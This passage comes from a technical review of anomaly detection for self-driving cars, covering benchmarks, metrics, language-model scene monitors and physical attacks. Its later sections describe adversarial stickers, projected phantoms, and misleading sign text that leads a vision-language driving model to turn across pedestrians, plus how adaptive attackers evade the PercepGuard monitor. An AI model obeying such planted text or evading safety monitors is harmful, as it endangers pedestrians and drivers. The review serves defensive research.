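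The mask approach also needs a lot of computing power. RbA and two related methods use a network with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car. The approach is hard to adapt to other network designs because it depends on how Mask2Former separates finding a region from classifying it.

### What the measures leave out

For pixels or laser points, researchers usually report AUROC, FPR95 and average precision. FPR95 here means the false alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes, where precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unknown and recall is the share of unknown pixels that the method flags.

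An unknown object usually covers a tiny share of the scene, so AUROC and FPR95 make detectors look better than they are. *ReinSeg* (2026), a method that combines lidar with camera images, reports that the 1,960 validation scans of STU, a lidar benchmark, contain 193,879,969 points, of which 87,499 belong to unknown objects. That is about 45 of the 99,000 points in an average scan. A detector with an FPR95 of 1% would flag about 42 of those 45 points along with 990 ordinary ones, so 96% of its flagged points would be wrong even though its AUROC could easily be above 99%.

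Average precision reveals this weakness because precision is the share of flagged points that are truly unknown. A detector that scores at random gets an average precision equal to the share of unknown points in the dataset, 0.045% here, so the same value can reflect very different performance on two datasets. All three measures also give more weight to large objects. If an image contains a nearby crate of 10,000 pixels and a distant box of 64, a method that finds the crate but misses the box detects 99% of the unknown pixels.

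Component measures count objects instead, so a small object counts as much as a large one. In Shoeb and colleagues' review, an object counts as found if the predicted region overlaps it by more than a set threshold. The F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), combines the numbers of objects found (TP), false objects (FP) and missed objects (FN). The reported figure is the average F1 score over several thresholds.

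But the camera benchmarks discard predicted regions of fewer than 50 pixels. With the camera in the distance example, a box 20 centimetres wide and high covers 8 × 8 = 64 pixels at 50 metres, and drops below 50 pixels at about 57 metres. A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 77 metres to stop. The benchmarks would therefore discard a correct detection made early enough for the car to stop. The same rule removes scattered false alarms that a planner would have to handle.

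### Obstacles staged for the camera

In the two main camera tests, an unknown is an object on the road that belongs to none of the 19 evaluated classes in Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street images.

The LostAndFound dataset dates from 2016. Zhao and colleagues report that it contains 2,104 images from 13 street scenes, with 37 types of obstacle, and that it labels only the obstacles and the free road, not buildings or the roadside. Researchers now use a filtered version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, which has 1,043 test images with 1,709 unknown objects. Its lighting, cameras and locations resemble those of Cityscapes.

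The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 benchmark, is less like the training data. It has 327 test images, some taken in snow or at night, with 388 unknown objects of 31 kinds. Nekrasov and colleagues classify both datasets as staged, meaning that people put the objects on the road.

The table gives results, in per cent, from Shoeb and colleagues' review. UEM adds a separate module that compares how likely a pixel is under models of unknown and familiar data. LR applies a similar comparison to regions from Segment Anything, a general segmentation model. PixOOD compares small image patches with the features of each known class. All the methods except PixOOD and those in the last two rows trained on sample outliers, usually objects cut from other photograph collections and pasted into street scenes.

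| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan: average precision | FPR95 | F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: average precision | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| LR | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
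| Ensemble | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 82.0 | 2.7 |

RbA has the best average precision on SegmentMeIfYouCan, but LR is far better at finding whole objects. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, LR again has the best F1 score but the worst possible FPR95. Its FPR95 is probably so poor because Segment Anything outlines only what a prompt points to. If prompts miss objects that make up more than 5% of the unknown pixels, those pixels get the lowest possible score, and catching 95% of unknown pixels requires flagging the entire road. FPR95 measures false positives only at that threshold, so it is misleading for a method that finds most objects cleanly but misses a few completely.

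The old scores do badly, and ensembles do worst. Part of the gap probably comes from the underlying network. Shoeb and colleagues computed the top-logit score on a modern pretrained network, DINOv2, and it reached an average precision of 42.7% on SegmentMeIfYouCan and 60.2% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Training the same network on sample outliers with a 2021 method raised these figures to 81.5% and 85.4%. The second figure is slightly above every result in their LostAndFound-NoKnown comparison, so better features may explain as much of the recent progress as better scores do. The outlier training also made the network about 2 percentage points worse at outlining familiar classes.

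Shoeb and colleagues consider these datasets saturated. More recent work tries to make detection faster and simpler. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) aims to make PixOOD fast enough for vehicles, and *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) reports strong results on both LostAndFound and the obstacle track without any training. The training-free method finds the road, then looks for objects on it. It did worse on RoadAnomaly, where unknown objects also appear on pavements, in vegetation and in the sky.

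The benchmarks partly share that weakness because they score only the road area. In a real car, another network has to find the road, and if it leaves an obstacle out of the road area, the obstacle detector cannot flag it.

### Sparse points in lidar

A lidar measures an object at fewer points than a camera does, and the number of points falls quickly with distance. Beams spaced 0.2 degrees apart vertically are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. A box 20 centimetres high therefore meets five or six beams at 10 metres, but only one or two at 50 metres. With so few points, its shape may be impossible to distinguish from a bump in the road. Other objects can also hide part of the box.

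Sparsity also makes realistic test data hard to create. According to Li and colleagues' review, some researchers inserted simulated objects into real scans, but others objected that the inserted points had unnatural brightness and lacked the shadows real objects cast. A network could learn to detect the insertion instead of the object. The review found no dedicated lidar benchmark for driving, and STU was designed to fill that gap.

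Nekrasov and colleagues recorded the STU dataset with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. It has 70 sequences with unknown objects, 68 of them staged. For the staged sequences, one person placed a chair, bucket, surfboard or other object on a quiet, low-speed road, two spotters watched for traffic, and a driver recorded the scene at up to 50 km/h. The team removed the object whenever a vehicle approached. In the other two, the car came across objects on public roads by chance.

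STU counts an object as unknown if it could endanger the car and does not appear in the training data. The benchmark ignores parking meters, lamps and similar objects that appear unlabelled in the training data. It also leaves out crashes and strange driving. The labels reach 150 metres, but the evaluation stops at 50 because much of the training data has no labels beyond that. Each object must also have at least five laser points. The distance and point limits exclude many of the objects that are hardest to detect with lidar.

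Methods designed for camera images mostly failed on laser scans. Of the original baselines, the ensemble had the best average precision, at 5.2%, while the top-logit score reached 0.95%. RbA reached 0.81%, with an FPR95 of 100%, though this version had no outlier training. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the networks often gave unknown objects a familiar label with high confidence. In one scan, a chair on the road was labelled "other-vehicle".

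Later work from the University of Melbourne improved these figures by making artificial outliers from road points. In *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) take a patch of road points, pull the far ones towards the sensor to make the patch compact, and raise it. Without the pull, the raised patch would be an unrealistic floating slab. The network learns to separate the resulting compact lumps from ordinary points.

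*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents NDP, a successor from the same group that shapes its artificial objects with smooth random noise. NDP also adjusts each point's score to account for roads and buildings supplying far more training points than bicycles. On the STU test set, it had an AUROC of 99.3%, an FPR95 of 3.3% and an average precision of 61.3%. The paper describes this average precision as more than ten times the previous best, but its comparison leaves out the group's own 2025 method.

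The object-level results are much less impressive. NDP clusters the flagged points into objects, and the benchmark counts an object as found if the cluster overlaps it by more than half. By that standard, NDP found 25.6% of the unknown objects, slightly fewer than the 26.1% found by the simple top-logit score. But NDP produced far fewer false objects. The published figures imply about 1.5 for every correct one, compared with about 89 for the top-logit score. That is a large gain, since no planner could use a detector that reports 89 false objects for every correct one.

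Some of those failures may be partial detections that would still make a car slow down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that NDP's boundaries are imprecise, and on a ten-point object, one or two misplaced points matter. But NDP found 50.5% of the objects on the validation set, twice the share it found on the test set, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which objects and streets a test includes.

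The choice of sample outliers also had a large effect. Average precision on the validation set was 2.1% when the only sample outliers were unlabelled objects from the training scans, and 67.1% when they were artificial lumps. Part of the gain may come from the lumps' resemblance to STU's objects, which also rise from the road. It would be useful to know how the method handles objects that hang from above or project from another vehicle.

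STU used a high-resolution lidar, and a network trained on one sensor may do worse on another with fewer beams. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds three datasets at different resolutions to study this. *DriveOSS* (2026) provides another lidar dataset and benchmark.

### Detectors that score the whole scene

Fog or a dirty lens affects the entire image, so a monitor can detect the problem without locating it within the image. In 2026, researchers compared nine whole-image detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. The families measure reconstruction error, the density of features, the distance to training examples, or the response of a generative adversarial network (a pair of networks, one trained to create images and the other to recognise them as fakes). The researchers made unfamiliar images by altering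 ordinary ones with three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes computed to cause errors.

Distance-based detectors were the most accurate and consistent across datasets and conditions, with density-based ones close behind. Reconstruction and adversarial-network detectors varied more and became less reliable under attack. Similarly, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested density scores on the features of four large pretrained models, using nine datasets, and found the scores clearly better than seven methods built for particular kinds of change.

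This favours feature-based monitors for detecting changes in weather or image quality. It provides little evidence about detecting chairs on the road, because the 2026 comparison altered familiar scenes without adding new objects. A monitor that reliably detects a simulated snowstorm, which changes nearly every pixel, could still miss the distant box in the earlier example every time, because the box changes only 64 of about two million pixels.

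### From staged tests to public roads

The staged tests contain few kinds of object. The SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track has 31. Even if these were a random sample of everything that falls onto roads, a method that found all 31 could still miss up to 9% of kinds, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because people chose them and had to be able to carry them. The 388 objects in the images add little, because many are the same obstacle repeated.

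The test sets also cover few places. Nekrasov and colleagues count nine streets in the SegmentMeIfYouCan track, five in the LostAndFound test set and six in STU's. By average precision, RbA ranks first on one of the two camera tests and seventh on the other, and PixOOD's ranks are reversed. A developer choosing between these two methods for a new city would learn little from either ranking.

Safety rules also keep the scenes simple. Researchers cannot drop a ladder from a lorry in dense traffic, so the objects mostly lie still in clear view. Shoeb and colleagues point out that the datasets lack unknown objects that move or are partly hidden, and that researchers have hardly studied how detection affects planning. A car should respond differently to an animal on the road than to lost cargo, but a mask labelled "unknown" does not distinguish between them.

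The false alarm rate is even harder to estimate. STU's test set has 8,022 scans, or about 13 minutes of driving at ten scans a second, a common lidar rate. That is far too little driving to show how often a monitor would interrupt ordinary journeys.

Poor test results predict performance on public roads better than good ones do. If a detector cannot outline a chair within 50 metres on a quiet street, there is little reason to expect it to cope with the same chair in heavy traffic. Only recordings from ordinary driving, with whatever objects happen to appear, can show whether a detector that succeeds on the quiet street also works in heavy traffic.

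## Using language models to recognise strange situations

A stop sign printed on a billboard is a semantic anomaly, and the anomaly scores described so far are likely to miss it. The perception model gives "stop sign" a high probability and computes features close to those of real signs in its training data. The billboard is familiar too, so softmax, energy and distance scores all look ordinary. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, point out that the detection is arguably correct, and that the car goes wrong because it ignores the sign's surroundings. They cite Tesla cars that braked for stop signs pictured on billboards, and others whose Autopilot disengaged behind a truck carrying unlit traffic lights.

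Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, define semantic anomalies formally:

A(x) = 1 if R(o_i, o_j) ∉ C for at least one pair of objects, and 0 otherwise

Here o_i and o_j are objects in the image x, R is the relation between them, and C is the set of relations that make sense on a road. For example, C includes "traffic light, mounted on, pole" but not "traffic light, carried on, truck". C is hard to write down because a hundred kinds of object make 4,950 pairs, each with many possible relations, and a driving dataset contains only the relations that the recording cars passed. A large language model has learned from a huge amount of text, much of it about ordinary life, so it can serve as a rough substitute for C.

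### From a camera image to an alarm

Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor checks the scene twice a second. The object detector OWL-ViT first compares the camera image with a list of phrases, such as "traffic light on a truck", and returns those that match. Software then inserts the matching phrases into a prompt with four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The prompt includes a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might take for a green light. The language model writes out its answers and labels the scene "normal" or "anomaly".

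A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can process the image of the scene directly, without the list of phrases. In both designs, the label must then reach the planner, but "anomaly" alone is of little use for choosing a response. The car should keep driving past the billboard but stop for a fire hose across the lane. The 2023 experiment produced only labels and left the choice of response to later work.

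### The first driving test

Elhafsi and colleagues built 69 episodes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Anomalies came into view 50 times. They were stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and oddities such as an elephant in the next lane. The monitor caught 46 of the 50 (92%). Mahalanobis distance caught 48%, and SCOD, a method that estimates the object detector's epistemic uncertainty, caught 30%.

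The monitor also flagged 22% of ordinary observations, and 46% of those in ordinary episodes with working traffic lights. At two checks a second, a 22% rate is one false alarm every 2.3 seconds on average. The scoring was also generous, because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged it even once while in view. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of checks would catch 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, since Mahalanobis distance had almost the same false alarm rate (21%) under the same rule and caught only half as many anomalies.

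Most of the errors came from the scene descriptions. OWL-ViT sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture of one on a billboard, perhaps because of the simulator's lighting. When the language model received perfect descriptions from the simulator, it caught all 50 anomalies and the false alarm rate fell to 8%.

The language model caught only 9% of ordinary perception errors, such as a misplaced box or a wrong label, while SCOD caught 80% at a similar false alarm rate. A car would therefore need both this kind of monitor and the older scores.

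### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

Large models answer too slowly for a car to wait on them at every moment. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) split the work between a fast stage and a slow one.

The fast stage uses an embedding model, which converts a description into a list of numbers so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. Engineers store the embeddings e_1, e_2, … of ordinary driving scenes in advance. On the road, the simplest version of the anomaly score for a new embedding e is:

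s(e) = − max_i (e · e_i) / (‖e‖ ‖e_i‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is similar to the nearest-neighbour score for image features, but it compares what the scenes mean. Suppose the store holds "traffic light at a junction" as (1, 0) and "truck in the next lane" as (0, 1). A "traffic light on a truck" at (0.7, 0.7) has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so its score is −0.71. An ordinary truck at (0.1, 1) scores −0.995. With a threshold of −0.9, only the traffic light on a truck raises an alarm. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of the stored scenes would score above it.

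An alarm starts the slow stage, in which a generative language model decides whether the anomaly matters and, if it does, picks one of several prepared manoeuvres. Until the model responds, the planner makes only movements that keep those manoeuvres possible, so the car usually slows down.

On a small onboard computer, object detection took 0.025 seconds, MPNet, a small embedding model, took 0.028 seconds, and Mistral, a larger model, took 0.32 seconds. Queries over the network with written-out reasoning averaged 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds for GPT-4. A car at 50 km/h travels 262 metres in 18.9 seconds.

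Sinha and colleagues also measured errors on simulated driving scenes from the 2023 work:

| Method | Input | Anomalies caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet embeddings | Text | 69 | 5 |
| Mistral embeddings | Text | 95 | 5 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | Text | 74 | 19 |
| GPT-4V, with reasoning | Image | 89 | 10 |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86 | 5 |
| CLIP embeddings, new routes | Image | 99 | 57 |

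Mistral beat GPT-4 because it could compare each scene with the car's own past driving. But the simulator gave both text embedding models perfect object descriptions, so their results don't reflect the errors that caused most of the problems in 2023. CLIP embeds the image directly, so it doesn't need these descriptions, but it mixes meaning with appearance. When its stored images came only from routes without anomalies, it flagged most ordinary scenes on the other routes because the streets looked new.

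The slow stage did well in a text-only test about an air taxi, where GPT-4 with reasoning intervened for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The complete system was tested on a drone, not a car. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, it always carried out the manoeuvre that the language model chose, while a planner that ignored the model's delay did so 23% of the time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but in the hardware test both GPT models needed far longer when they wrote out their reasoning.

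### Tests on real and rare scenes

More recent tests use photographs and video of real roads. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, collected twelve reported failures, including flags that a car misidentified as traffic lights and lines of spilled salt that resembled lane markings. They also used OWL-ViT to describe the scenes, but its list of phrases included descriptions of these cases, such as a maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights. The test can therefore show whether a language model reasons sensibly about a good description, but not whether the monitor would notice a scene that nobody had thought to describe.

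In SAVANT, a method by Brusnicki and colleagues, a vision-language model describes the road, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather in four separate queries. In a fifth, it judges the image together with those descriptions, without using the phrase list. This raised recall, the share of anomalies caught, by about 18.5 percentage points over simpler prompts. Running five queries per image is slow, so the team used the method to label thousands of photographs, had people correct many of the labels, and trained a smaller model to answer in one query. That model reached 90.8% recall and 93.8% accuracy.

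If half the test images were ordinary, as in the team's 1,020-image test set, those figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3%. At one image a second, that would be more than 100 false alarms an hour, although ordinary driving may well be easier than photographs from a collection of difficult scenes. Recall may be lower in new places, since the training and test photographs came from the same collection. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) found that a model they had trained on some scenarios was 94% accurate on new variants of those scenarios but only 74% accurate on unfamiliar ones.

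Adejumo and colleagues check whether the car's action fits the scene, which is closer to what a planner needs. Their monitor takes a short clip that ends before the outcome and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares this prediction with the car's motion. In one example, the model recognises that a stop sign is painted on a billboard and predicts "continue", so the monitor reports an anomaly when the car stops. Without scenario-specific training, the monitor was 83% accurate on 235 clips, compared with 74.5% for asking a single question about the whole video.

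The monitor was much better at spotting needless reactions than failures to react. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 cases where the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 where the car failed to react to a real hazard that looked unusual. Failing to react is usually more dangerous. A video model generated all the clips, so the results may not carry over to real roads.

The largest of these tests had less favourable results. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips of crashes, near misses and other rare events. GPT-5 correctly explained the event in 20% of clips when asked what was "unusual" and in 37% when asked what was "dangerous". Its best result with any prompt was 47%. Models often described the road fluently but left out the hazard, or invented vehicles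 and actions. Models with extra training on driving data had no consistent advantage.

GPT-5 also answered "true" for 98% of clips when asked whether they contained an unusual or dangerous event. This result doesn't measure false alarms, because every clip contained such an event and a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100%. Many of the clips show collisions between ordinary vehicles, so a model could do badly on this test and still recognise a stop sign on a billboard.

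### Speed, wording and compression

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut a seven-billion-parameter model's response time from about 25 seconds to half a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. On clips made for the hazard test in the UK driving exam, the model caught 51 of 66 hazards (77%) but also flagged 84 of 180 ordinary segments (47%). Such a monitor would be fast enough to use at low speed, but its frequent false alarms would keep interrupting the journey.

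Runwal and colleagues set goals of at least 90% recall and 80% precision, and count the precision goal as met. Their 82.8% precision comes from a separate test on still photographs, mostly of damaged roads. Because 79% of those images were anomalous, flagging every image would have given 79% precision. On video, precision was 38%.

Speeding up a model can also break it without any obvious sign. NF4, a method of compressing the model's numbers to four bits, gave the best recall on the still photographs, so a developer who tested only on photographs would have chosen it. On video, the compressed model caught only 7 of the 66 hazards.

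Small changes to the prompt can also change the model's answer. In two of Elhafsi and colleagues' examples, listing the same objects in a different order reversed it. Adejumo and colleagues raised the accuracy of the single-question monitor from 62% to 75% by adding an instruction to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them, but they chose the wording from more than 30 versions by testing on the same clips, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. An attacker could exploit this sensitivity by placing misleading text in the scene.

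### What belongs in the car

The delay matters less when the model runs offline. Adejumo and colleagues' monitor took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, and most clips lasted five seconds. That speed is acceptable for reviewing recorded drives. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes using a vision-language model to search driving logs for rare events. The model scores each clip from 1 for routine driving to 10 for the most extreme cases, and a wrong score affects at most one training clip.

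Manalu and colleagues write that leading commercial systems have begun to use video models on the vehicle itself for real-time narration. Describing the drive is much less demanding than deciding whether to brake. Some newer models combine vision and language with direct control of the car, but their broad training does not automatically produce safe reactions. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested six driving models, including four of this type, on objects that appear in the car's path, and found that they reacted weakly and "often barely at all". Brief extra training on edited scenes made one of the models brake much more reliably, even for objects that were not in that training.

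None of these monitors is guaranteed to catch a given share of anomalies on the road. Sinha and colleagues prove that their vehicle can carry out the manoeuvre the language model chooses if the answer arrives in time, but the proof does not cover bad choices or anomalies that the fast stage misses. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers of safety-critical systems normally have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe and will remain so throughout its working life. Making that case is hard for a monitor whose answers can change with the order of a list, and developers would have to repeat the tests after every change to the model, its compression or its prompt.

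The planner can limit the harm from wrong answers by restricting what the language model's answers can do. If an alarm can only slow the car or prompt a request for help, a false alarm delays the car and perhaps raises the risk of being hit from behind. Letting the language model cancel a detected stop sign is riskier, even though this is the right response when the sign is only a picture on a billboard. If the model could do this, a mistake like OWL-ViT's in the 2023 experiment, where it described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, could make the car drive through a junction without stopping.

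## Deceptive signs, patches and projections, and the checks that catch them

Billboards showing stop signs have accidentally made cars brake, but people can also arrange such images on purpose. Each kind of camera deception leaves a different trace, so no single check works for all of them. Stickers on a real sign change part of its surface but not its shape or position. A printed patch, which an attacker can attach to any object, alters one region of the image, so covering that region usually restores the right label. A projected pedestrian has no depth, and the texture of the road may show through it. Text aimed at a vision-language model is plainly visible but may conflict with the rest of the scene, as when a sign tells the car to turn across a busy crossing.

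### Altered signs in the laboratory and on production cars

Researchers distinguish hiding attacks, which stop a model from detecting a real sign, from appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that isn't there. RP2, an early attack that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018, uses stickers on a real sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives RP2's reported success rate as 63.5% against the model used to compute the stickers and 18.9% against other models. The lower figure is the relevant one for most cars on sale, because manufacturers keep their models secret and an attacker has to compute the stickers on a substitute model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

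Wang and colleagues tried RP2 and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), on four production cars. They can't name the four because of an agreement with the manufacturers, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They drove each car at 5 mph past a stop sign or a 25 mph sign on a rooftop car park in bright sun, and repeated each set-up three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

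| Attack | Success against unseen models in the original paper (%) | Set-ups that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |

The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful set-ups worked in all three runs, on the same car, and only for stop signs. With only three runs, the true success rate could, at 95% confidence, be as low as 37% for a set-up that succeeded every time and as high as 63% for one that failed every time.

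Part of the gap may come from how the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If there are n such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with an independent probability p, then:

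P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one works at all ten only 35% of the time, while an appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each one works at least once 65% of the time. Real moments are not independent, since a sticker that fools the model at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 19, but repeated moments still make hiding harder and appearing easier. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks in this way, some with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model.

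Memory can't fully explain the results, because every attack failed on the one car that didn't remember signs, and the two successful attacks were on a car that did. The substitute model also seems to matter, since each of those two attacks worked with one substitute and failed with the other. The test covered driver assistance, where the system displays signs to a human driver. A driverless car has to act on the signs it detects, though it may also have a map to check them against.

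### Projected images

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues use "phantom" to mean a flat image that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The Tesla also braked for a pedestrian they projected onto the road, and a Mobileye 630, a camera-based warning device, issued false notifications for projected road signs.

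Nassi and colleagues suspect that the Tesla follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, responding to an object in the camera image even when its radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing. This policy makes sense when the radar misses a real pedestrian. A phantom is also an appearing attack, meaning it makes the car detect an object that isn't there, so a car that remembers signs could keep reacting after the image is gone.

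These results come from hardware of 2020 and earlier, so they are little evidence of how current cars would respond. In an earlier paper from the same group, also titled *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that nobody had yet encountered such attacks outside research.

### Text that a model takes as an instruction

Cars that use a vision-language model to choose manoeuvres can be deceived more simply, because the model may follow any text it can read. *CHAI* (2025) describes a test of GPT in DriveLM, a driving pipeline. GPT first decided to brake at a junction, but when a sign with misleading text was in view, it chose to turn left across the path of crossing pedestrians. It still listed the pedestrians and the other vehicles in its reasoning. The attack also worked with text in Chinese and in Spanish, which many English-speaking bystanders would not understand.

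In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited real street images and gave a model driving commands. When told to drive ahead, the model turned right in a scene where a billboard read "TURN RIGHT →", but drove on in another where a real sign read "Road Closed". Telling the model to ignore all text would fix the first error but guarantee the second. The model needs to work out who put the text there and whether it applies to the car.

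Newer models still have this problem. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 general-purpose vision-language models on tasks for wearable devices rather than cars, and found that they struggle to separate text in the scene from what the user wants. The attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give directions, which are also tasks a driving planner would use it for. They also worked better when the text suited its surroundings, so a plausible road sign is probably more dangerous than an odd command on a wall.

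### Why ordinary anomaly scores miss good deceptions

An attacker who computes a pattern to produce a wrong label can keep adjusting it until the model assigns that label a high probability. Suppose a sign classifier gives an ordinary stop sign the logits (9, 5, 5) for stop, speed limit and yield. Its top probability is 0.965 and its energy is −9.04. A well-made sticker might change the logits to (5, 12, 5), which gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.998 and lowers the energy to −12.0. The higher top probability and lower energy both make the altered sign look more familiar than the unaltered one.

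Attacks are less likely to defeat feature distances by accident. Distance-based scores held up best in the comparison of nine whole-image detectors described earlier, which included four adversarial attacks. But an attacker who knows the features can look for a pattern whose features are close to those of real speed limit signs. A phantom may not need such a pattern, because a picture of a real pedestrian or sign can have much the same features as the original. Ordinary scores are therefore useful mainly against careless attacks, and the checks below look for something else wrong with the scene.

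### Does the object move like its label?

An attacker could mount a screen on the back of a car so that the car behind labels it "person" and brakes hard on a motorway. PercepGuard, a monitor that Man, Muller and colleagues present in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, looks for this mismatch between an object's label and its motion. The object detector and tracker supply a label c and a series of boxes, each with a position, height and width:

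b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i)

A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, reads the boxes without seeing any pixels. At each step it updates a running summary g of the object's movement:

g_i = R(b_i, g_{i−1})

A final layer turns the summary into a second label, c′. Once the network has processed a minimum number of boxes, the monitor raises an alarm if c′ differs from c. A person's box is usually tall and narrow and tends to appear near the edge of the image. A wide box that stays in the centre while the car travels at 100 km/h almost certainly belongs to a vehicle.

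On recorded street driving, PercepGuard had a false alarm rate of 5% per tracked object. With 20 objects in view, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% if the errors are independent. PercepGuard could decide from five frames, which Man and colleagues equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos had only five frames a second, so those five frames covered about a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, the same number of frames may show too little motion to tell a car from a person.

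The next table gives the detection rates against the largest patch tested, which was 60×60 pixels in a 416×416 image. An adaptive attacker knows how PercepGuard works and designs the patch to evade it as well as fool the perception system.

| Attacker | Monitor also uses speed data | Attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the monitor | No | 100 |
| Adaptive, alters camera input | No | 85.7 |
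| Adaptive, alters camera input | Yes | 99.4 |
| Adaptive, alters camera and lidar | Yes | 97.9 |
| Adaptive, alters camera and speed sensor | Yes | 85.3 |
| Adaptive, alters all three | Yes | 72.7 |

Without speed data, an adaptive patch can stretch the box upwards until a car has the outline of a person. If the monitor also receives its own car's speed, it can flag a "person" who keeps pace with the car at 50 km/h, despite the outline. But the improvement from 85.7% to 99.4% is hard to interpret because the first figure comes from real street videos and the second from a simulator, where the false alarm rate was also higher, at 8%. In physical trials with a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, including adaptive ones.

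Other groups have had worse results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which promotes a rival defence, reports an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 attack sequences that made a detector label cars as pedestrians. For comparison, a 99% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would give an F1 score of about 0.97 if half the objects in a test were attacks. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifts an object's box slightly without changing its label, and PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes. Man and colleagues didn't design PercepGuard for this kind of attack, but a planner that relies on the box could still make a dangerous choice.

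Motion checks can't catch most sign attacks either. A stop sign and a speed limit sign at the same spot move across the image in the same way, and if the detector misses a sign, there is no bounding box to check.

End-to-end driving systems may not output labels or boxes. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector for these systems that learns to recognise inconsistencies between images from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two successive moments. This should suit attacks that tamper with the camera images, but it seems less suited to a printed poster, which is physically present and looks much the same to every camera that can see it.

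### Are its light, surroundings, surface and depth plausible?

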